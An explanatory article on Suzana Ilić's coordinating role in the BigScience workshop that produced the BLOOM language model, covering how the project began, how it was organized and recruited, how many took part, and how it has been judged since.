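# Suzana Ilić's organizing role in the BigScience workshop and BLOOM

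## Suzana Ilić and the origins of the BigScience workshop

Suzana Ilić is a computational linguist and a founder of Machine Learning Tokyo (MLT), a volunteer-run nonprofit for machine-learning education and open source. In 2021 and 2022, Ilić helped coordinate BigScience, an open research workshop that built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The AI company Hugging Face hosted the workshop and employed Ilić as a technical program manager. The author notes to *NLP needs to be open*, a VentureBeat article by seven participants, describe Ilić as "co-leading the organization of BigScience". Most of the written record concerns the organizing group as a whole, so a reader must infer Ilić's own share from titles, credits and a few datable documents.

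### What a large language model is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It treats text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, the technical report on the model, write the probability of a text of T tokens as a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here x_t is the token at position t, and x_{<t} is all the tokens before it. For "the cat sat", the product is the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". A program that can estimate each of these factors can also generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text.

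The oldest language models got their estimates by counting how often each short run of words occurred in a collection of text. Longer runs made the tables of counts grow exponentially, and a run that never occurred in the collection had no count. Neural networks avoid the tables. As a researcher explained to CNRS News, the magazine of the French research organization CNRS, the network takes the first word of a sentence and predicts the second, then the third, comparing each prediction with the actual word. After a wrong prediction, the training procedure slightly changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right word more likely. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters. BigScience set them by training the model this way on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte text collection that the workshop assembled for the purpose.

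By 2020 researchers had found that these models tend to improve as they get larger, and that a large model can often do a task it was not specially trained for if the user describes the task in words and perhaps adds a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 popularized this way of using models. Both findings were reasons to build bigger models.

### Why private laboratories built most of them

Bigger models cost more to train, and Le Scao and colleagues write that by 2021 only well-resourced organizations could afford to train them. Most of these were companies, and until shortly before the report they had mostly not released their models. BigScience's journal version of the report, *BLOOM* (2024), narrowed the claim about release to models that generate text by predicting the next token. Models that learn by filling in missing words, such as BERT, had long been released openly. EleutherAI, a grassroots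 research collective, was the only non-corporate group outside China then developing large text-generating models.

Academic researchers did not have a large language model of their own comparable to GPT-3. In BigScience's *Introduction*, a page on the project's aims, the organizers pointed out that even people with access to GPT-3 could not see its training text or its checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. They argued that without these, nobody outside OpenAI could properly study where the model's abilities or biases came from. They added that several companies were each spending energy on much the same training, and that the resulting models usually centred on English.

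Ilić also made this case publicly in the VentureBeat article, which uses the same word, "stranglehold", for the technology giants' position. The article therefore reflects a view the organizers shared more than a personal one. In June 2022, Jernite, Ilić and colleagues made the argument more political in *Social Context of LLMs*. They wrote that development in private laboratories leaves out most of the people the systems will affect, and that regulators can then respond only after harm has occurred.

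These arguments all come from people who were building the alternative and would be expected to make a strong case for it. The cost of training and the closed state of GPT-3 are not really in dispute, but the idea that an open collaboration would do better on bias or accountability was still a hope.

### The talks and the computing grant

BigScience grew out of talks about what Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France, could offer AI research. In *BigScience*, the organizers' own case study, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) date the first talks to late 2020 and early 2021 and name three participants: Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and its chief science officer; Stéphane Requena of GENCI, which promotes high-performance computing in France; and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the CNRS computing centre that operates Jean Zay. The machine had close to 2,700 graphics processors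 (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. The three soon settled on a very large language model, on the order of 100 billion parameters.

Others soon joined, including Victor Sanh and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face's science team and French researchers from universities and industry, according to BigScience's *Short history*. BigScience's *Founding members* lists the institutions that helped write the application for computing time. Their interests were broad. One group worked on detecting fake news, and another, in Dijon, wanted better language models to explain how the human brain responds to language. A linguistics laboratory at the University of Paris had already adapted GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to French, with just over one billion parameters. The model now under discussion would be about a hundred times that size, which helps explain why these laboratories needed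 a shared machine.

In February 2021 the group applied for five million GPU hours on Jean Zay, about a fifth of the machine's annual capacity. Its roughly 2,700 GPUs would supply about 23.7 million hours if they all ran without a break for a year. GENCI awarded the grant.

The application put forward openness, inclusion and responsibility as its three values. Akiki and colleagues connect these values to the grant's aim of letting a wider range of people, especially those outside the richest American industrial laboratories, define, develop and question a model of about GPT-3's size. They also place the project in the context of a widely read critique by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who had warned of the risks of treating ever larger models as the main route to progress.

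These values made the project much harder to run. Akiki and colleagues concede that a far smaller team could have trained a multilingual model by filtering an existing text collection, but would have missed the goals of inclusion and responsibility. A project that invites lawyers, linguists and philosophers from dozens of countries needs far more coordination than a few engineers with a supercomputer do, and Ilić came to do this kind of work.

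In BigScience's *Organization*, the organizers credit Wolf, Requena and Lavallée as the "early driving force" behind an open collaboration modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and its Large Hadron Collider. Unlike CERN, which is a permanent institution with its own staff, BigScience was not permanent and had no legal identity. After the project passed 200 participants, the organizers chose the looser form of a research workshop, with shared tasks and planned to last one year. They nicknamed it the "Summer of Language Models 21".

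### One year or a year and a half

Akiki and colleagues date the start of the project to January 2021, a month before the grant application. Le Scao and colleagues say it began after GENCI awarded the grant. Both accounts can be right, since the first counts from the earliest organized work and the second from when the work became possible.

Sources also give two dates for the public launch. Akiki and colleagues refer to a "May 2021 launch event", but the organizers' own page, BigScience's *Kick off event April 28th 2021*, puts it on Wednesday, 28 April. The page is the better evidence because it gives the weekday and the hours of two identical online sessions, timed for different parts of the world. Akiki and colleagues probably rounded the date to May, since the organizers commonly described the workshop as running from May 2021 to May 2022, as on the conference page INLG 2021's *BigScience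 Workshop*.

Training began on 11 March 2022, on 416 of Jean Zay's processors, and BigScience (2022) expected it to last three to four months. The closing workshop took place on 27 May, online and in Dublin, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, while the model was still training. BigScience released BLOOM in early July. The technical report followed in November and the case study in December, by which time some participants had moved to successor projects.

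The workshop lasted thirteen months from the kick-off to the closing event. People who wrote about it while it was running, including Ilić, called it a one-year project, which had been the plan. A Meetup announcement for a talk Ilić gave during BLOOM's training describes it as a "one-year long collaborative research initiative". Looking back, Akiki and colleagues write of "one and half years". They do not explain how they count, but January 2021 to the release in July 2022 is eighteen months, and stopping at the closing workshop gives nearly seventeen. They suggest the closing workshop in May for anyone who needs a finishing point, but they note that several groups carried on after it.

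### When Ilić joined

The case study does not name Ilić among the people who started the talks, which is unlikely to be an oversight because Ilić is one of its seven authors. In the *Short history*, the organizers mention Sanh and Jernite but not Ilić. The page on founding members describes only institutions, so it cannot show whether Ilić was involved. Ilić may have had some part in the project before the February application, but nothing on record points to it.

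The earliest possible trace of Ilić's role in BigScience is in *Working Groups*, a shared document where participants signed up for tasks. It lists Ilić as a chair of the workshop organization group, together with Matthias Gallé and Angela Fan. The entry describes the group as "organizing the first kick-off live event", which would put Ilić in the role before the kick-off on 28 April 2021.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the organizers kept editing the document and warned in it that the chairs were "evolving". Some parts are plainly newer than others, since the group for data tools has three chairs in the table of contents but four in the body. The entry for Ilić's group also mentions a folder of past newsletters, which would be odd for a project still preparing its first event. Someone may well have added Ilić's name after the kick-off without updating the old status line.

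Two later sources give firmer evidence of Ilić's presence, though neither gives a starting date. In *Community week using JAX/Flax for NLP & CV*, a forum thread about a Hugging Face event of July 2021, a user asks "@Suzana" and a Hugging Face colleague for access to the event's chat channel. The request suggests that Ilić was already working with the company by about that time, but it is unrelated to BigScience. The VentureBeat article is about BigScience, and it gives Ilić's Hugging Face title and describes Ilić as co-leading the organization. It was written after the workshop started in May 2021, by which time the project had more than 500 researchers. The organizers had counted about 260 in their early description of the committees, and Jernite and colleagues counted over 1,000 in June 2022, so the article dates from the workshop's period of growth.

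Ilić most likely joined in the spring or summer of 2021, after the founders had applied for the grant and shortly before or after the public launch. Ilić's role is beyond doubt by the closing workshop, since *Proceedings of BigScience Episode #5* (Fan, Ilic and colleagues, 2022) lists Ilić as an editor alongside Fan, Wolf and Gallé. On this evidence, other people had the idea for BigScience and bid for the supercomputer, and Ilić helped run the workshop that followed.

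## What interviews, job titles and author credits show of Ilić's role

By the time Ilić joined BigScience, she had been running a volunteer community, MLT, for several years. Her fullest account of it is in *Suzana Ilić — Cultivating Machine Learning Communities*, a podcast interview by Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning developers. The page is dated 23 April but gives no year. The interview most likely dates from 2020. Ilić said in it that she had written her first machine-learning code three years earlier, and she was probably writing such code by 2017, because two papers of hers that used neural networks came out in 2018. She also said that MLT was about two and a half years old, which would put its start in late 2017.

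### Machine Learning Tokyo

Ilić, a linguist, and her co-founder, whom she calls Yuvraaj, started MLT because they wanted company while they learned. Yuvraaj came from electrical engineering and wanted to run machine learning on microcontrollers, the small computers inside appliances. They met every week to write code. Word spread, and within a few weeks the group outgrew the co-working space it used at Yahoo in Tokyo.

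For the first six months the members worked through tutorials. Then engineers with full-time jobs at Japanese companies began to teach five-hour workshops, in which about 50 people typed along while the instructor built a model from scratch. Ilić said that at first the organizers "really didn't know what we were doing." People brought laptops with different software, and the technical problems eased only when the organizers moved everyone to Google Colab, a service that runs code in a web browser. The hardware sessions were smaller and less structured. MLT supplied the parts, and teams chose their own projects and presented them at the end of the day.

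Ilić put the community at about 4,500 members, with no full-time employees. The biographical note on the same page gives "more than 3000", and TWIML's *Suzana Ilić*, a guest biography on the site of a machine-learning podcast, gives 2,000. The figures most likely differ because websites kept reusing old biographies while the group grew. Membership was also loosely defined, since anyone could join by signing up on Meetup, an events site, and never do more. Ilić told people who wanted to teach or contribute code to "join slack and talk to me", so active volunteers joined through her, at least at that stage.

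TWIML's *Exploring Causality and Community with Suzana Ilić* (2020), the notes to an interview from that October, describes Ilić as a computational linguist at Causaly. She was product manager there and led the team developing its software for extracting causal relations. She had therefore led paid developers as well as volunteers before Hugging Face hired her to coordinate other people's work.

### Why Ilić wanted outsiders in machine learning

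Ilić's case for opening up the field came from her training. As a master's student, she studied emotion in text with simple statistical tools. They gave her a rough impression of a collection of texts but could not handle metaphor, humor or sarcasm, so she turned to machine learning, hoping it would do better.

Ilić's author page in an online archive of computational-linguistics papers, *Suzana Ilic*, lists two 2018 papers on irony. For one, she and three colleagues built a detector using word representations that change with the surrounding sentence, and it achieved the best results at the time on six of seven datasets. The other describes an entry in a competition to detect ironic tweets. The system beat the baseline on the development data but generalized poorly to the test data.

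She wanted specialists in other subjects to make the same move. As an example, she told Weights & Biases about a two-day course that MLT taught at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, where astrophysicists, chemists and computational biologists all worked with different kinds of data. She thought machine learning might give such people new insights. She advised newcomers to build on what they already knew instead of starting from zero. They still needed some programming, though, and she said that research and industry needed people with strong mathematics and computer science "just as much or even more".

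In an interview before she joined BigScience, Ilić named data as what the field underrated. In her experience, people wanted to design algorithms and raise accuracy scores, and they treated the data as a nuisance. BigScience later put a large part of its effort into data, but the interview doesn't show whether she influenced that.

MLT was open to everyone, but that had not been enough to bring in Japanese speakers or women. Language worried Ilić most. Tokyo's two other big machine-learning communities, the TensorFlow User Group and Deep Lab, worked in Japanese, while MLT, which was about the same size, worked in English. Ilić said she was always looking for ways to avoid "these isolated communities". She described one small remedy, in which about twelve bilingual engineers translated a set of Stanford course notes into Japanese. Women were also scarce, and at one early workshop Ilić was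 the only woman in a room of 60 engineers. MLT began to run events for women with support from Google Japan and the company Mercari.

People in places without a machine-learning group often wrote to Ilić for advice, and she told them to start one. She advised them to begin with a problem that interested them personally, because the founder would do much of the early work, and to keep going, because she thought consistency was the key to MLT. If they met online, they wouldn't need to find a room or a sponsor. MLT's online reading group on mathematics drew more than 1,000 sign-ups from around the world, and beginners attended the same sessions as people with doctorates in the subject.

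This is all Ilić's own account, given to a sympathetic host, and sign-up numbers do not show how many people attended or what they learned. It does show that she had experience getting unpaid people in several countries to work together, which was the main difficulty BigScience faced.

### Job titles and public statements in 2022

Ilić's title at Hugging Face was technical program manager, a job that involves planning and coordinating the work of many teams. Other short biographies from the period describe her part in BigScience slightly differently from the VentureBeat note. In the note to the June 2022 article by Jernite and colleagues, she is "co-leading the BigScience organization", which could mean the whole project. The announcement of a talk that spring has the narrowest wording, "co-chairing the BigScience organization working group". This is probably the most accurate description,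 because it agrees with the participants' shared sign-up document and the broader phrases can easily refer to the same job.

According to the abstract of the talk, apparently given at University College London, Ilić would show how a decentralized, community-driven project could work toward accessibility, transparency and responsible development. Participants would jointly design the model's release strategy, and Hugging Face's products would provide the infrastructure for data, models and tools. The two-sentence abstract, which also advertises Hugging Face, her employer, is the nearest thing to a statement about BigScience by Ilić alone.

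The June article develops the argument much further, but Jernite, Ilić, Giada Pistilli, Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell share equal credit for it. They argue that the people language models affect are excluded and should be involved during the design, when their input can still influence what data goes into the model, which tests it must pass, and who controls the data and the model afterwards.

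To organize this, Jernite and colleagues distinguish ethics, law and governance, which discussions of AI often conflate. They define ethics as what people ought to do and take on voluntarily, whereas law carries penalties. Governance turns ethical and legal conclusions into everyday procedures. They ask the same four questions about the project, its data and its model: who is affected, which values should guide the choices, which laws apply, and what procedure will account for both the values and the laws. For the data, for example, the people affected include those who wrote the texts or appear in them, and one resulting procedure was a standard agreement between data owners and the organizations hosting the data.

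The argument is weak where it moves from the people a model affects to the people who took part in BigScience. The five authors describe the participants as researchers with a variety of academic backgrounds. A lawyer or linguist on the project may well see how a model could harm job applicants, but the applicants themselves still have no say. The authors partly concede this kind of limit, since they claim only to have made "meaningful progress" in the time they had.

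### What the author credits mean

The technical report *BLOOM* has hundreds of authors, sorted into ten overlapping lists. Ilić is on four of them. Le Scao and colleagues define these as follows:

| List | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| Major Contributors | People without whom BLOOM "would not have happened", people who spent over 20% of their time on BigScience, or both |
| Dataset | People who found, organized or processed data, including everyone who signed any of three papers on it |
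| Broader Impacts | Writers of the ethical charter, the license and the model card (BLOOM's public description), and people who studied privacy, social effects or the carbon footprint |
| Organization | People who coordinated BigScience, and everyone who signed the organizers' case study |

Ilić is listed fifth of the 35 Major Contributors, but her position does not reflect the size of her role. Le Scao and colleagues deliberately put Teven Le Scao first and listed the other 34 in random order. Bibliographies that print only the first few names therefore give her prominence by chance.

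Ilić's inclusion on the list is limited evidence of her role. The threshold is twenty percent, or one day in a five-day week, which a program manager assigned to BigScience would meet through working hours alone. Her colleagues may have thought BLOOM would have failed without her, but the definition does not require this, so her inclusion does not show it.

The other three credits also don't show exactly what Ilić did. She signed the ROOTS paper, which was enough to put her on the Dataset list regardless of her work on the data. Seven of the eleven people on the Organization list, including Ilić, signed the case study, which was enough to put them there, so the list is less selective than its length suggests. Her title and her role as chair are better evidence that she coordinated the project. The most visible item under Broader Impacts is the ethical charter, and Pistilli coordinated its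 drafting, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Giada Pistilli*. Ilić may have helped to write it or earned the credit some other way.

The six lists without Ilić's name are more informative. They cover tokenization (the rules for cutting text into pieces), prompts, the model's architecture, engineering, evaluation and applications. Le Scao and colleagues gave credit generously, putting many people on several lists, so her absence from all six is fairly good evidence that she did not design, train or test the model. The irony papers show that she could do technical research, which suggests that she was doing a different job.

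Ilić's place in the ROOTS paper's author list is consistent with an organizing role. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) lists five authors with equal credit first and five people from Hugging Face last: Violette Lepercq, Ilić, Mitchell, Luccioni and Jernite. Machine-learning papers often list people who supervised or coordinated the work last, although customs vary. She is tenth of 18 authors on the 2024 journal version of a paper about BigScience's catalogue of data sources, but that part of the list is nearly alphabetical.

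Ilić's most specific credit comes from the closing workshop, where she shared responsibility for a definite product, the proceedings, with only three other people. The front matter, *Challenges & Perspectives in Creating Large Language Models* (2022), lists Ilić, Fan and the two other editors as the event's organizers and program chairs, who normally oversee the choice of papers. The volume contains twelve papers, including EleutherAI's account of its own large model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Ilić wrote none of them.

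Elsewhere it is impossible to say which decisions were hers, because the organization group worked and published collectively. Akiki and colleagues write that planning would have been harder without two program managers, one full-time and one part-time, but they name neither, though Ilić was presumably one of them.

No source gives the number of people she recruited, either. MLT would have been an obvious place to look for volunteers, and *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (2022) records that BigScience ran an online session on Asian languages with MLT in late 2021. Ilić was very likely involved, but the paper does not credit her with arranging the session.

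### After BigScience

Ilić seems to have left Hugging Face in the second half of 2022. The June article still lists the company as her employer, while the December case study lists MLT. Affiliations on papers can be out of date, but Akiki and colleagues apparently updated theirs for the case study. Gallé is listed at Naver Labs Europe in the May proceedings but at the company Cohere in the case study. The ROOTS paper, posted in March 2023, again lists Ilić at Hugging Face, probably because she worked there when the group built the collection.

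The case study is also the last substantial reflection on the workshop as a whole that credits Ilić as an author. The 2024 catalogue paper, on which she has 17 co-authors, discusses lessons from collecting the data. She does not appear to have published her own account since. Her Hugging Face profile still lists BigScience among her organizations and gives her interests as "LLMs, Open Source, Open Science".

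She has continued to run MLT. By 2026 Machine Learning Tokyo had held more than 300 events and described itself as a community of 12,000, although the member counter on the same page showed 10,765. One of its newer activities is a monthly online reading group on how companies decide what their AI systems should and should not do. *Model Behavior Study Group* (2026), the notice for the 30 January session, listed OpenAI's published rules for its models as the reading and set aside half an hour to read together and half an hour for discussion. Participants needed no technical background. The reading list is on Ilić's GitHub page. Another session covered an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write the principles for an AI system, which is close to what Ilić and her co-authors had called for in June 2022. Neither session's notice mentions BigScience.

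## How BigScience was organized, by its organizers' own account

The fullest description of what Ilić's organizing group did is a case study she wrote with Christopher Akiki, Pistilli, Margot Mieskes, Gallé, Wolf and Jernite. They presented it in 2022 at a workshop on research collaborations at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Three of the seven worked for Hugging Face when the paper came out, and Ilić had worked there during BigScience. Because they were judging their own project and had reasons to be kind to it, their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

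### The working groups

The organizers first proposed 10 working groups, which reflected the interests of the people who had joined before the launch. Participants could start new groups when they saw a need, and the number grew to 30. Some groups designed the model or kept it running on the supercomputer. Others gathered data, planned tests or estimated the carbon footprint. Legal scholars and philosophers worked on ethics and law, and 30 legal scholars spent a week comparing the rules that apply to language models in different countries.

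Each group had a few chairs, who organized its work as they saw fit, and members did as much as they had time for. The organizers encouraged people to join more than one group so that the groups would share information. They also let groups move away from work on BLOOM. The groups on biomedical and historical texts became separate projects, which Akiki and colleagues count as a success because they wanted participants to gain something from BigScience as well as contribute labor.

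Together with the communication groups, the group that Ilić helped chair ran the events, helped new people join, and tried to keep everyone informed about what the others were doing. It did not build any part of the model.

That was difficult because the groups depended on each other's results. Ideally, one group would have settled the rules for handling data before another looked for sources. A third would then have prepared the texts and a fourth analyzed them, and the analysis would have led to better rules. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so the text collection had a deadline, and the groups did much of the work in parallel, "with more or less success".

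### Communication and consensus

Most of the discussion took place on Slack, a workplace chat service. Hugging Face let participants into its own company account as guests, with access to the channels of the groups they had joined. The groups kept their documents in a shared online folder that everyone could read but only a group's members could edit, and participants also debated in the margin comments. Programmers settled many technical questions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they could discuss each proposed change. The chairs of all the groups held a call every two weeks. Every participant was sent a newsletter, and the project held six live events for everyone, including the kick-off and the closing workshop.

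The organizers preferred writing to meetings because it let people in any time zone take part. In practice, live meetings remained the best way to explain anything subtle, though they were hard to schedule across continents. The organizers also wanted groups to decide by consensus, which meant dealing with every concern from people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise before going ahead. The chairs had to make sure that such people in other groups knew a decision was coming.

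BigScience's ethical charter dealt with questions on which people were likely to disagree, so its drafters first needed an approach that would suit participants from many cultures. They chose value pluralism, which here meant that people could rank the charter's values differently but could not dismiss any of them as less important. They connected this with the Confucian idea of harmony. They also distinguished intrinsic values, which the project would hold permanently for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which served the intrinsic ones and could change. They classed inclusivity as intrinsic and interdisciplinarity as extrinsic, because they saw interdisciplinarity as a means of making people feel that they belonged.

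The drafters then had to define each value, and these discussions became emotional. They alternated live meetings every two weeks with periods of written comment. Getting people involved took a lot of effort, and participation rose only after they had a first draft to react to. The organizers sent out a questionnaire to adopt the final version. This left less room to argue over individual points, but it reached people who had no time for long discussions of ethics.

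A fairly small group seems to have written the charter, and a larger group then approved it. That is a reasonable way to write a document with hundreds of people, but the consensus is weaker than the rule suggests. Akiki and colleagues do not report how many people answered the questionnaire or whether anyone objected.

In a later study, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had built or adapted open language models, including BigScience. They found that decision-making power in BigScience remained concentrated at Hugging Face and that the company's chief science officer, Wolf, had the final say. The case study, which Wolf co-wrote, does not mention this authority. The two accounts are compatible if the groups settled most matters by consensus and Wolf decided when they could not.

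### Recruitment

The organizers wanted to reach people outside their own networks before the goals were fixed, so that newcomers could help set them. They looked for grassroots organizations, advocacy groups concerned with the internet and equity, national libraries, and universities with at least one faculty member in language technology. They chose among these by region and expertise. They explained the project to each person they contacted and said where they thought that person's knowledge would fit. Most people agreed to a video call, and those who could not join often suggested a colleague.

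An unnamed BigScience interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the organizers sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations, then put out an open call that drew around 1,000 participants. The interviewee said they spent a lot of time looking for people in places where the project lacked participants, such as South America, and tried to tailor each invitation.

Akiki and colleagues worried about "helicopter research", in which outside institutions develop resources for a language or community and keep control of them. Adding participants from underrepresented places would not solve this if the same few institutions still led the work. The organization group therefore approached individuals about becoming chairs and asked what would make it easier for them to serve.

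This is one of the few tasks in the case study that belonged specifically to Ilić's group. She may have approached some of the chairs herself, but the case study does not identify who did. It also does not report who the chairs were, where they lived, or how many accepted after being approached this way, so it is hard to tell whether the effort worked.

### How many people took part

More than 1,200 people registered and received access to the communication channels. Afterwards, the organizers could identify 365 of them, about 30%, who had contributed directly to a released product.

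One reason for the gap is that joining was easy. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compares BigScience with a collaboratively written data science handbook and a Mozilla working group on trustworthy AI. Leaders of these communities said that many members only listened to meetings or read the chat. They considered this normal and thought it let people look around safely before contributing. Other members may have helped in ways that left no record, such as arguing over a draft or explaining something to a newcomer. So probably more than 365 people did useful work, but nothing suggests that the number was close to 1,200.

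Estimates of the number of countries also vary. BigScience's page on data governance, written while the workshop was still growing, gives 50. The organizers gave 60 in a June 2022 article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The case study, published six months later, gives 38.

| Source | People counted | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience, data governance page | Nearly 600 researchers | 50 |
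| Montreal AI Ethics Institute, June 2022 | Over 1,000 participants | 60 |
| Akiki and colleagues, December 2022 | 308 traced contributors | 38 |
| Linåker and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1,000 contributors | 66 |

The earlier figure of 60 countries apparently covers everyone who had joined, while the 38 countries come from a map of 308 traced contributors. A country with only one or two members would be missing from the map if none of them could be traced, so the drop does not mean that the organizers had exaggerated. The figure of 38 is the better answer to who built BLOOM, though it omits 57 of the traced contributors. It is also based on where people lived, so a Nigerian researcher in Paris would count under France.

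Later accounts have blurred the difference. The journal version of *BLOOM* applies the figure of 38 countries to participants in general, and Linåker and colleagues describe more than 1,000 people as contributors. The case study's written list of the 38 countries contains only 29 names and omits the United States, although the case study says the largest group came from there.

### What 24 participants said

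When the project ended, the organizers surveyed participants, and 24 people answered, about 2% of those who registered. Even if all 24 were among the traced contributors, they would be under 7% of that group. People who answer a closing survey are also likely to have stayed until the end and enjoyed the work. The answers are useful as comments from insiders, but the percentages are very weak evidence of what participants in general thought.

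The respondents were very positive about communication within their working groups and much less so about communication between groups. Some disliked how hard it was to get oriented after joining late, when there were already so many channels and groups. Ding and colleagues suggest this was because BigScience's groups had firm deadlines, so the opportunities to start contributing depended on the stage of the work, whereas a volunteer could start on the data-science handbook at almost any time.

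These two complaints bear directly on Ilić's work, because the organizing groups were responsible for communication across groups and help for newcomers. On this evidence, coordination worked less well than the work inside the groups, though the 24 responses do not show how common the problem was. It would be unfair to blame the organizers for all of it, because nobody could have followed everything with 30 groups working in parallel.

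Respondents also criticized the dominance of English, which Akiki and colleagues thought would be hard to change. The next most common language in the answers was German, which is not one of the 46 human languages in ROOTS. This is another sign that the respondents may not have been typical.

Most survey respondents had a background in computer science, sometimes combined with a field such as linguistics or law, and most said they had worked with other computer scientists. Only a few came from outside computing. The case study presents the mix of disciplines as one of BigScience's main achievements, but these answers only modestly support that claim. The journal version of *BLOOM* gives nearly the same list of fields for the backgrounds of all registered participants, and the list may have come from this survey.

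When asked what they would do differently, most respondents wanted "a bit more steering", an earlier start for participants, or more funding. An EleutherAI developer who spoke to Linåker and colleagues was more critical of how BigScience made decisions. The developer thought that committees are slow and that, when a decision has to guide dozens of people, they end up looking for a compromise instead of agreement. EleutherAI leaves final decisions about its most widely used software to a core team, so the developer already preferred another way of working. Still, the survey answers suggest a similar criticism, and they come from people who liked the project.

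Almost 70% of respondents, which would be 16 or 17 people, said they would join a successor project, and nobody ruled it out. Most also thought BigScience had achieved nearly all its goals, though not perfectly.

### Volunteers, money and the host company

During the project, the organizers repeatedly discussed whether to turn BigScience into a legal entity that could raise money and hire staff. They decided against it, mainly because it would have taken too long. Staying informal also let people who worked in industry join as individuals without much involvement from their employers, whereas a formal consortium would have required their managers' approval. But the lack of a legal entity made joining harder for people at companies whose legal departments closely monitored employees' activities.

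It also left BigScience unable to pay its contributors or cover expenses such as license fees for data. Most survey respondents had joined as volunteers because they wanted to learn something or believed in the goals. Other participants hoped for publications, contacts or a job. The work had to compete with people's other deadlines. Unpaid work is easier for people with secure jobs and flexible hours, which probably made it harder to recruit the wider range of people the organizers wanted. Akiki and colleagues do not discuss this effect.

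When volunteers and consensus could not produce a result in time, Hugging Face often supplied the resources. The organizers say it is "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved what it did without them. They do not give the size of this contribution, but Linåker and colleagues report that most of the company's employees took part and that between 12 and 45 people worked on BigScience full-time. The range probably reflects changes during the project. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. BigScience was therefore a volunteer project with a substantial paid team at its center, and Linåker and colleagues classify it as a "company-sponsored" grassroots project.

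Hugging Face benefited too. The BigScience interviewee said that lessons from the workshop had influenced the company's model-sharing site and several of its software libraries. Former participants took code and techniques to other AI companies, including Mistral and Cohere. Neither the study by Linåker and colleagues nor the earlier one by Ding and colleagues is fully independent, since each has a co-author at Hugging Face. Akiki and Jernite also co-wrote the earlier study, and its lead author, Jennifer Ding, worked on the later one. Even so, Linåker and colleagues report more about the company's power than the case study does.

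The dependence on Hugging Face outlasted the workshop, because BLOOM is still on the company's site. In late August 2026 the press reported that the chipmaker Nvidia would buy Hugging Face, and on 3 September Nvidia's chief executive confirmed the agreement, at a price of $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site will "remain an open platform" and that users will not need Nvidia's hardware. The sale is expected to be completed in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarized by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

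The sale shows a drawback of staying informal, because BigScience has no organization of its own that could own the model or negotiate with a new host. BLOOM is fairly safe, since anyone can download and keep a copy. The discussions on the company's Slack are harder to preserve, and they may be the best remaining record of who did what.

### The two program managers

Akiki and colleagues found planning difficult because they wanted to adjust the project's goals in response to participants' feedback, and at first they did not know how many people would join or what skills they would bring. The project's two program managers, both Hugging Face employees, made planning easier. Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that similar projects put significant resources into these roles from early on.

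If Ilić was one of the two, she was helping to assess the value of her own job. But her six co-authors also signed the recommendation, and some of them had worked on the parts of the project that needed planning. Interviews by Ding and colleagues give the recommendation some support. All three communities they studied treated program and community management as leadership roles, and BigScience filled some of its leadership positions through Hugging Face's formal hiring process. Ding and colleagues call this management "glue work" and consider it crucial when the members are volunteers in many countries.

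An account from Masakhane, a grassroots group that works on African languages, is less open to the charge of self-interest, at least regarding BigScience. A member told Linåker and colleagues that the group had relied on volunteers to manage its community, but the volunteers left when their lives or jobs changed. Masakhane decided to hire a community manager.

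## What the workshop produced and how it has been judged

BigScience's main products were ROOTS, BLOOM and BLOOM's license. The plainest description of Ilić's part in them is in the ROOTS paper's list of contributions, where Laurençon and colleagues write that she "coordinated the organization of BigScience working groups." The list credits other people with gathering texts and writing filters, which supports the view that she organized people and did not handle data. It names Violette Lepercq as the primary project manager for the final cleaning, so Lepercq may have been the project's other program manager.

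### Choosing languages and finding text

The organizers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to join. On the advice of language communities, they widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages of Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any group of three or more fluent participants could then add another language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing of its texts. Le Scao and colleagues explain in *BLOOM* that the organizers wanted to avoid the errors common when software selects text in a language that nobody on the project can read.

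The rule made the choice of languages depend on who had joined. Basque, a fairly small language, was probably included this way. Japanese was not included, although MLT is based in Tokyo. No explanation is on record, but MLT worked in English, so perhaps no group of three took on Japanese.

Participants then built a catalogue of possible sources, such as newspapers, radio archives and existing datasets. Much of this work was done in online hackathons between October and December 2021 that each lasted one to six hours. Masakhane co-organized the hackathon on African languages, and LatinX in AI, a network for Latinx researchers, co-organized the one on Latin American Spanish. Ilić's community, MLT, co-organized the one on Asian languages, but Laurençon and colleagues credit only Francesco De Toni with leading a hackathon.

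*Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* reports that only 41 people submitted entries across all the hackathons, fewer than the organizers had wanted. Eleven of them answered a survey afterwards, and just one lived in Japan. Most respondents had heard about the events through BigScience or its partners, so the hackathons did little to reach new people. The task was also harder than it sounds because the form grew out of a list of almost 40 items, and volunteers often could not find out who controlled a source or what license it had. By mid-December the catalogue had 192 entries, 37% of them with no license information. Three survey respondents had added sources covering nearly all the target languages without knowing most of those languages, which was not what the organizers meant by language expertise.

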